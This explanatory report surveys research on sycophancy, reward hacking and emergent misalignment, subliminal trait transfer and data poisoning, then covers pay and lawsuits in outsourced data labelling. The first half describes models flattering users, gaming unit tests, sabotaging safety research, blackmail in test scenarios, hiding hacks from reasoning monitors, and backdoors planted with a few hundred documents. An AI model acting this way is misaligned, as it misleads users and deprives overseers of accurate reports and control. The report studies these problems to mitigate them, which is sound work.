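Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users, such as by praising a weak essay because the user wrote it or abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that human ratings contribute to it.

Researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants tended to rate a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more highly when the user said they liked it. When the user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. If the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

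To look for the cause, the team examined 15,000 of the comparisons that crowd workers had made for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. GPT-4 tagged each pair of answers with 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

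A bias that small can still have a large effect after training. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and raters choose it 56 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score it higher by log(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. If a lab trains a model against that reward as far as it will go, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting model, the result is:

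new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11. A model that originally agreed 10 per cent of the time would then agree about 55 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops earlier, and rewards for truthfulness work against the increase.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false answer higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also did worse on the harder misconceptions, so more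 ratings from the same kind of people would not have solved the problem.

Human ratings only partly explain sycophancy. Claude 2's reward model was trained on human ratings for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, and selecting answers with the reward model reduced some forms of it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

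OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April.

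The ratings came from ordinary users rather than paid raters. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, so this case can't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves. The trial failed to catch the problem because it also measured whether people liked the model, which flattery can improve. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over faults in behaviour, even when the metrics look good.

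### Who rates, and with what instructions

People do not always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score how strongly the answers in three public preference datasets agreed with the user. It counted agreement as a fault only when the user was wrong or the claim needed a challenge. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

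| | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowd workers | Visitors to a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made a false moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

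Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. On false claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. The datasets differ in their conversations as well as their raters, and the researchers did not train models on them. Even so, the contrast suggests a lab can reduce sycophancy by changing its raters and instructions, and by ordering more examples where the user is wrong.

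Replacing the raters with a model does not remove the risk, because a model can turn a pleasant-sounding principle into a flawed rubric. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on rubrics for the opposite values. The team had chosen values that were likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones had effects in both directions.

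### Cheating that spreads

Flattery can sway a human rater but not a unit test. However, a model can learn to pass a unit test without doing the work, which results in bad code. A study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 found a more serious harm called emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other situations.

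*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the Anthropic study, in which researchers gave models hints about ways to cheat, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat. In later tests they also sabotaged AI safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share their developers' aims, none of which the coding tasks had rewarded.

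Jose and Stastny built a smaller version with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and made some of the tests wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

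The researchers then put the models in invented situations. In one, a model working for a trading firm would gain influence if a human colleague broke the rules, and it could fabricate evidence that this had happened. In another, the model had information it could use to blackmail someone and stop a new monitoring system. Misbehaviour rose at about the point in training when the models began cheating much more often, and it did not rise in models that never learned to cheat.

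Their explanation is that models already associate cheating with bad character. When training rewards the cheating, it strengthens other behaviour that goes with it.

### Remedies for the spread

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread, presumably because cheating with permission is little evidence of a model's character. Jose and Stastny got the same result with an instruction that included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models scored about as well on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

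They also tried to give the model this belief before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A lab therefore can't rely on a model's stated values to predict how later training will change it.

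Inoculation prompting may not always work either. Another team repeated Anthropic's experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. A model might pass a lab's tests but misbehave when a customer's request resembles its training tasks.

The simplest remedy is to fix the graders. When Jose and Stastny trained the model on the same problems with the loopholes closed, it didn't learn to cheat and the misbehaviour didn't appear. A vendor's quality checks are therefore also a safety measure for labs that buy training environments. The experiments don't establish how many faulty tasks a batch can contain before the model starts to misbehave, because every task in them allowed cheating, whereas a purchased batch would contain both sound and faulty tasks.

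Demonstrations can also teach models to cheat. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained on examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the cheating more likely to carry over. A lab that saves high-scoring trajectories as training examples should still check that the model got those scores without cheating.

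### How often current models cheat

Some models cheat far more often than others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that scored the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut. The highest rate was 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had learned from automatic checks without human demonstrations.

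Cheating rates vary even more among newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, covering 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. All of these companies use reinforcement learning, so the wide range suggests that automatic grading does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

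A low score on one test is still limited evidence. The UK AI Security Institute tested five earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, running each 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the evaluator METR reported that their activity had seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

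According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of the behaviour its models were learning from the training data.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Developers can often catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit justification. If developers penalise such passages to discourage cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its reasoning and cheating anyway.

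In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

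If the 26 per cent rise took the number of hacks from 1,000 to 1,260, the model would have left 112 of them unmentioned in its reasoning at the start and about 459 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded about 10 per cent fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a full-sized one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

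This also makes falling rates of misbehavior harder to interpret. When METR assessed an earlier OpenAI model that cheated openly, it found the openness somewhat reassuring, because more serious problems would probably have been visible too. METR said it might worry that later models had "learned to evade detection" if they misbehaved much less, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Gray Swan's low rates would be more convincing with evidence that the developers had not trained on the models' reasoning.

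### Traits hidden in model-written data

A model that writes training data for another model can pass on traits unrelated to anything in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
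2. They have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on those requests and responses.
4. They ask the student about animals. If it now favours cats, the trait has passed through the numbers.

A much simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a single internal value in the teacher affects both its preference for cats and how often it writes the digit 7. The instruction about cats raises that value, and the share of 7s rises from 10 to 11 per cent. A student with the same internal wiring can imitate the numbers most easily by raising the same value, which also strengthens its preference for cats. A reader would not notice the extra 7s, because a random list of 100 digits contains about ten, and chance typically moves that count up or down by three.

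Real models spread such effects over a great many values. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the instruction as adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The pattern leaves slight traces in everything the model writes, and the student reconstructs the pattern from those traces. This would explain why only some traits pass on, because a steering vector captures some concepts much better than others. The account does not fully explain the size of the effect in every setting.

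Checking the text's content offers little protection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect survives filters that remove badly formatted responses. It also warns that a student model is likely to inherit any malicious traits its teacher has, as well as harmless ones.

### When subliminal learning is likely to matter

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model. The simplified case shows why, because the value that controls the 7s might affect something other than cats in a model with different wiring. The review of model collapse reports no transfer between different original models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions newer work that found some transfer when the requests covered a wide range of subjects.

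Even when models share the same original model, how reliably traits pass between them varies. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task. In text summarisation, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. Transfer is weaker when developers adjust all of a model's weights instead of using a cheaper method that restricts the changes, and one of Google's small Gemma models was much less susceptible than one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to be passed on together, so a lab that tests only for the trait it knows about could miss others.

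In the training-data market, the risk of hidden traits passing from one model to another is probably greatest inside the labs. The main condition for transfer is that both models come from the same original model. A lab meets it when it trains several specialists from one model and uses their answers to teach another, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. If one specialist had learned to cheat, the new model might still pick up the tendency even after the lab removed the dishonest answers. Transfer is less likely when a vendor's worker secretly pastes in answers from another company's chatbot, because that chatbot usually comes from a different original model.

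Demonstrations can also strongly affect safety. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that supervised fine-tuning is a particularly effective stage for changing Gemini's behavior. If models write the demonstrations, choosing the teacher model deserves as much care as filtering its answers.

Methods for detecting hidden traits in training data are improving. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* can identify these traits and prevent their transfer without making the student model worse at its task, though the tests so far cover only animal preferences. A lab can also examine the finished student directly. It then doesn't need to find the trait in the data, but it will detect the trait only if it thinks to test for it.

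### Tampering by a supplier or worker

Someone could also put examples of harmful behaviour into training data on purpose. In a backdoor attack, these examples teach a model to behave harmfully only when a particular phrase appears. Ordinary tests rarely contain the phrase, so the model can pass them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of tampered documents to compromise a large model as a small one. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, trained 72 models of four sizes and tried to make each produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250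 tampered documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest models' training data.

Those documents went into pre-training, which mostly uses text from the web. In a smaller experiment on fine-tuning, the team trained a version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of tampered examples rather than their share of the data. Fine-tuning data is closer to what vendors sell, and the researchers name outside contractors as a possible route for an attacker to insert tampered examples. They add that the practical feasibility of such an attack is "less well studied".

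The result applies most directly to purchased demonstrations, because a lab trains its model to imitate them. With reinforcement learning tasks, the model writes its own attempts, so an attacker would have to tamper with the task or its grader, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. This is somewhat reassuring, because labs usually train a model in several more stages after fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

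Bought batches are also much smaller than pre-training collections, so they are easier to inspect. If 250 examples in a batch of 10,000 are bad, a random check of 200 has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. With the same 250 in a batch of a million, the chance is about 5 per cent. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem, which is easy if an innocent-looking request comes with a dangerous answer and much harder if the change is subtle. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that attackers could use subliminal learning to tamper with data, and reading every example would not reveal that tampering.

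A lone expert who spends four hours on each task would struggle to write enough bad examples to affect a model, and colleagues would review some of them. An intruder with access to a vendor's files is a bigger concern because they could reach many people's work at once. Reports of the Mercor breach describe theft rather than altered data, but an intruder who can copy files may also be able to change them. A lab can reduce this risk by recording who wrote each item, limiting any one source's share of a batch, and keeping a secure record for detecting later changes.

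### The case for automatic and model feedback

Despite these risks, automatic and model feedback has safety advantages over human ratings. For example, a lab can correct it without waiting for new human labels. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers.

A program or model also applies the same standard to the first answer and the hundred-thousandth, without fatigue. This consistency makes a mistake easier to trace to one line of a rubric or one faulty test, but the mistake recurs across the whole batch until someone notices it.

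Having a model judge which responses are more harmful also spares people from reading disturbing material all day. A model made the harm comparisons for Constitutional AI, which would have taken people about 3,000 hours at one minute each. People still saw some disturbing material, because they wrote some of the harmful prompts and judged the finished models.

Written principles have another advantage over the accumulated tastes of anonymous raters, because a company can publish them and outsiders can object. Publishing the principles does not settle who should choose them. Chalkidis found that all the companies in his survey aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful models, but that it was often unclear who had the authority to set those aims. In practice, the developers seemed to decide for themselves.

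How well published principles work also depends on the rubrics used to grade answers against them. "Supportiveness" would look harmless on a public list, but the rubric Claude Opus wrote for it penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". Companies that want outside scrutiny would need to publish their rubrics too, or let independent evaluators read them.

A lab can lower the risk by keeping the feedback it trains on separate from the feedback it uses to check the result. If unit tests and rubrics provide the rewards, a small group of experts can judge the finished work without the lab using their scores in training, and a monitor can check reasoning that no grader has penalised. The experts may still like flattery, but the model will not have learned from their scores how to flatter them.

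## Pay, conditions and the law in data work, 2021 to 2026

To train a filter for harmful text, a lab needs examples that people have read and labelled. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text to Sama for its workers to label. Sama, once a non-profit that gave digital piecework to refugees in Kenya, was by then a for-profit company based in San Francisco, with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. It called itself an "ethical AI" company.

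### What Sama's workers did for OpenAI

Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* from internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI wanted a tool to detect hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. It later built the tool into ChatGPT and also used the labels to help remove toxic text from training data. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total, and Sama assigned about three dozen people to the work, with one team for each subject.

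The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one about every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, or one about every eight minutes. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said the counselling was unhelpful and that they seldom got any because of the pressure to work faster. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, for individual or group sessions.

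Some passages were also hard to classify. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story about a rape still counted as sexual violence if the victim's reaction changed partway through. The documents don't record an answer.

Junior labellers earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. After tax they took home at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Senior workers who checked the labels could take home as much as $2 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the most.

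OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which a junior labeller took home between 11 and 12 per cent. The rest had to cover taxes, benefits, offices, team leaders and the people who checked the work, as well as any profit. By comparison, Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of what it bills, but they cover their own taxes and expenses.

Whether Sama's pay was low by Kenyan standards depends on the comparison, because Kenya sets different minimum wages for different jobs and places. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a study that put pay at Sama's delivery centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times the country's formal minimum wage. Perrigo used the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, for comparison. A receptionist who worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month at that rate would also earn about $301.

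### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

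Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Four employees told Perrigo that their managers gave a different reason, a TIME article about Sama's Facebook moderators. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which was about 29 per cent of a junior worker's basic salary and bonus combined. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the project was "a way to provide for our families".

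### Did a job at Sama leave people better off?

There is unusually good evidence that jobs at Sama raised workers' earnings, at least while the work lasted. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Training combined with a referral to a job at the delivery centre raised average monthly earnings by 37 per cent, and by 60 per cent among women, and cut the unemployment rate by 10 percentage points. After two and a half years, people who got the training without the referral had gained nothing in earnings or employment.

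The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence that the jobs helped than that the training did. Participants who had worked at the delivery centre and left also reported higher earnings, which suggests the experience was useful elsewhere, but this comparison is weaker because people with better prospects may have been more likely to leave. The trial also took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract, so it can't show what happens when a customer leaves and a thousand people with similar skills look for work at the same time.

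Higher pay also does not resolve the complaints about disturbing material. A job can raise someone's income and still damage their health, and the trial's published results on earnings do not cover health.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits against Sama concern content moderation, in which people decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Sama also sold training data work, a separate service, and both raise the question of who is responsible for workers a technology company hires through a vendor.

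Meta, then called Facebook, opened a moderation centre in Nairobi with Sama in 2019. That year Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, led an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him. According to Vota, the dismissal letter accused Motaung of putting Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Motaung sued both companies in 2022, alleging exploitation and damage to moderators' mental health.

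A second case followed when Sama left content moderation in January 2023 and dismissed more than 180 moderators. According to DW's *Kenya*, Sama cited economic reasons, while the moderators said they were dismissed for complaining and trying to unionise. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a history of the dispute, reports the moderators' claim that Majorel, the firm that took over the contract, told its recruiters, on Meta's instructions, to avoid people from Sama.

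Forty-three moderators brought the case, and the group grew to about 185. They want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to Newsday, or about $8.6 million each. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) over trauma and exploitation.

Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The courts have so far rejected the first argument without finally deciding the second:

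| Date | Step in the case over the dismissals |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The labour court suspends the dismissals |
| April 2023 | The court finds that it has jurisdiction |
| May 2023 | The court orders Sama to pay April salaries it had withheld from some moderators |
| June 2023 | A judge extends the contracts until the case ends and orders Meta to provide psychiatric care |
| August 2023 | The two sides agree to mediation, which later fails |
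| December 2023 | A judge finds that Meta is not in contempt of court |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rules that the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones a ruling, which delays progress towards a trial |

Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators, reported that in the June order the judge had found Facebook to be their "true employer" and therefore legally responsible for them. But the order, which The Citizen quotes, was interim, and an interim order can protect people's jobs while a case continues without settling who employed them. Meta said it would appeal.

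Interim orders also have to be enforced. *Kenya* (Njanja, 2023) reports that the May order on salaries came after unpaid moderators picketed Sama's headquarters and applied to the court again. According to DW, the mediation collapsed because the moderators thought the companies' offer was too low. Three years after they sued, the moderators had still had neither a trial nor a final award.

Meta's general defence is that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Its contracts may include that requirement, but the lawsuits concern what happens when a partner doesn't meet the terms, and whether the workers can hold Meta to them.

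### Sama loses Meta and closes

Sama kept labelling AI data for Meta after Sama gave up content moderation. In early 2026, workers in Nairobi reported seeing intimate footage that people had recorded with Meta's smart glasses. Meta said it had users' consent for human review, and ended its work with Sama because Sama did not meet Meta's standards.

On 16 April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi after failing to persuade a customer to stay, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) confirms that the customer was Meta. In TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026), Sama says the affected staff received living wages, full benefits, medical cover and on-site counselling.

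Because these people were employees, section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act entitled them to a month's notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. Junior workers at the delivery centre stayed for an average of 25 months in 2020, so a typical one would have been due about a month's wages in severance.

TIME (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was liquidating and had blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. Legal costs may well have been heavy, but Sama had also just lost Meta, a customer of nine years that supported more than a thousand of its jobs. It is hard to say whether Sama would have survived the lawsuits if Meta had stayed.

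The liquidation makes Meta's legal position much more important to the moderators. If they win only against Sama, they will have to claim from whatever the company has left, alongside its other creditors. A week after the announcement, The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that workers are left pursuing a contractor while the company that benefited distances itself (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*).

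### When a platform leaves a country

Freelancers have much less protection than Sama's staff had. In March 2024 Scale AI abruptly closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Kenya and several other countries, and people who relied on it for income lost access to their accounts. Remotasks treated them as independent workers, so it did not offer them the notice and severance that a Kenyan employer owes its staff.

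Hourly pay is a poor guide to the value of data work, partly because a freelancer in Nairobi could earn more per hour than a Sama employee one week and nothing the next. A monthly wage also covers slow days, sick leave and time spent learning new instructions.

### Where the global averages come from

Articles about data work often quote a worldwide average of a few dollars an hour. One common source is a survey published in 2018 by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. It covered 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks on five English-language platforms. They averaged $4.43 per hour of paid work, or about $3.30 when unpaid time was included. The median was $2.16.

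The survey is useful evidence on crowd work in 2017 but a poor guide to data work in 2026. It left out office employees such as Sama's and people who could not work in English, and it came before labs started hiring lawyers and doctors in large numbers. It is also hard to tell from an average across such different countries whether the pay covers rent in any one of them.

Averages within one company can also mislead. Mercor's average was $85 an hour in October 2025. If one in six of its paid hours had gone to people on $21, the other hours would have averaged about $98. The company average was about four times the lower-paid group's rate.

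### Professionals on short contracts

Many of the newer data workers live in rich countries and have degrees. For a joint article in 2026, The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 of them, including professionals who had lost other jobs. The workers described projects that ended without notice and software that monitored them while they worked.

In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that had paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour, then invited them to join a similar one at $16, a cut of 24 per cent. An employer can also cut wages, but a contractor whose project has ended has little bargaining power, especially when thousands of others have received the same invitation.

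Vendors have reason to monitor workers, since they bill labs by the hour for people they have never met. Keystroke records or screenshots can also help catch those who submit a chatbot's answers. But monitoring software measures activity, so someone who spends ten minutes thinking about a difficult legal question may look idle, and workers who know this have a reason to keep typing.

Workers have different opinions of these jobs. A cancelled project is an inconvenience for a salaried doctor who does three hours a week out of interest, but someone who has lost a full-time job may depend on the same project for rent and health insurance. Meta's reassigned engineers disliked similar work, but they kept their salaries when an assignment ended.

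### What an advertised rate is worth

The advertised rate applies only to hours that the vendor counts. Suppose a contractor joins a project at $50 an hour and spends the following time on it over three weeks:

| Activity | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Application, interview and test | 4 | $0 |
| Reading instructions and training | 6 | $0 |
| Waiting for tasks to appear | 10 | $0 |
| Correcting rejected work | 2 | $0 |
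| Accepted work | 30 | $1,500 |
| Total | 52 | $1,500 |

The effective rate is $1,500 for 52 hours, or about $28.85 an hour. An American contractor also pays the employer's share of payroll taxes, about $106 here, which lowers the rate to roughly $27. If the vendor pays for the training, the contractor earns another $300 and the rate before tax rises to about $34.60.

Short projects have a lower effective hourly rate, because the first two items take just as long. If the vendor cancels the project after ten hours of accepted work, and the contractor has not had to wait or correct anything, the contractor earns $500 for 20 hours, or $25 an hour. Contractors who join several projects a year can spend weeks training for work they never receive.

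Unpaid time matters most at lower rates. California's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour in 2025. Someone on $21 would fall below it after spending more than about 16 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, and a rate of $16 is below it even with no unpaid time. The minimum applies to employees but not to genuine independent contractors, so employee status can be worth more to a worker than a rise in the advertised rate.

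### Employee or contractor?

American employees generally have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, and pay for training their employer requires. Contractors have none of these rights, but the label in the contract doesn't determine which group a worker belongs to. Under federal wage law, courts look at whether the worker depends economically on the company or really runs a separate business.

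California uses a stricter test for most jobs. A worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

- The worker is free from its control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an established independent trade of the same kind.

The second condition is hard for a vendor to meet, because making training data is its usual business. Detailed instructions and monitoring software also make it harder to show that a worker is free from control. Vendors can reply that contractors choose their own hours, turn down projects and work for competitors. California applies a looser test to some licensed professionals, including lawyers and doctors, when they practise their profession, but a lawyer who writes grading criteria for a model may not be practising law.

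Workers have brought class actions against Scale, Surge and Mercor. Former workers on Outlier, Scale's platform for better-paid writing and expert work, sued in December 2024 and January 2025, claiming that the company had misclassified and underpaid them. Another group sued Scale over psychological harm from disturbing material. A case filed against Surge in May 2025 also challenges unpaid training.

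In May 2025, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into whether Scale complied with federal wage law. That decision did not stop private lawsuits, which companies often settle. Workers may then get some money, but no court decides whether they were employees, and the vendor can keep using the same contracts.

### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives workers a better starting position. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive applies to companies that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work through a website or app, including online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. Many data vendors appear to fit that description.

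If the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A Spanish translator who rates chatbot answers could use the vendor's deadlines, scoring and screenshots as evidence. Each country decides which facts trigger the presumption, so the directive may be more useful in some countries than others.

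Its rules on software also protect genuine freelancers. Platforms have to explain how their automated systems affect people's work, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data on them while they are not working. These rules would address some complaints about monitoring and sudden exclusion, although a human can still close an account for a bad reason.

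The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it doesn't protect a labeller in Nairobi who works for a European customer. A vendor could respond by recruiting fewer people in the EU, as long as the project doesn't need their languages or qualifications.

### Which remedies work?

The best evidence comes from the trial in Nairobi, but it is about access to jobs rather than working conditions. Its results give donors and governments a good reason to fund job placements instead of training alone. No comparable experiment has tested counselling, exposure limits or paid waiting time for data workers.

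Promises in a contract are not enough alone. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers had individual counselling, limits on explicit content and the right to refuse work without a penalty, but the four workers gave very different accounts. To find out which is right, a lab could interview workers without their managers, check the daily targets and pay for independent inspections. These checks would add a noticeable cost to a $200,000 contract, which is an argument for including them in the price from the start.

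Ending a contract to enforce standards can also hurt the workers. Sama's decision to stop labelling explicit text protected workers from the material but cut their income. After Meta decided that Sama fell short of its standards, more than a thousand people got redundancy notices. A lab could instead require the vendor to fix the problem by a deadline, and guarantee workers several months' pay if the work has to stop.

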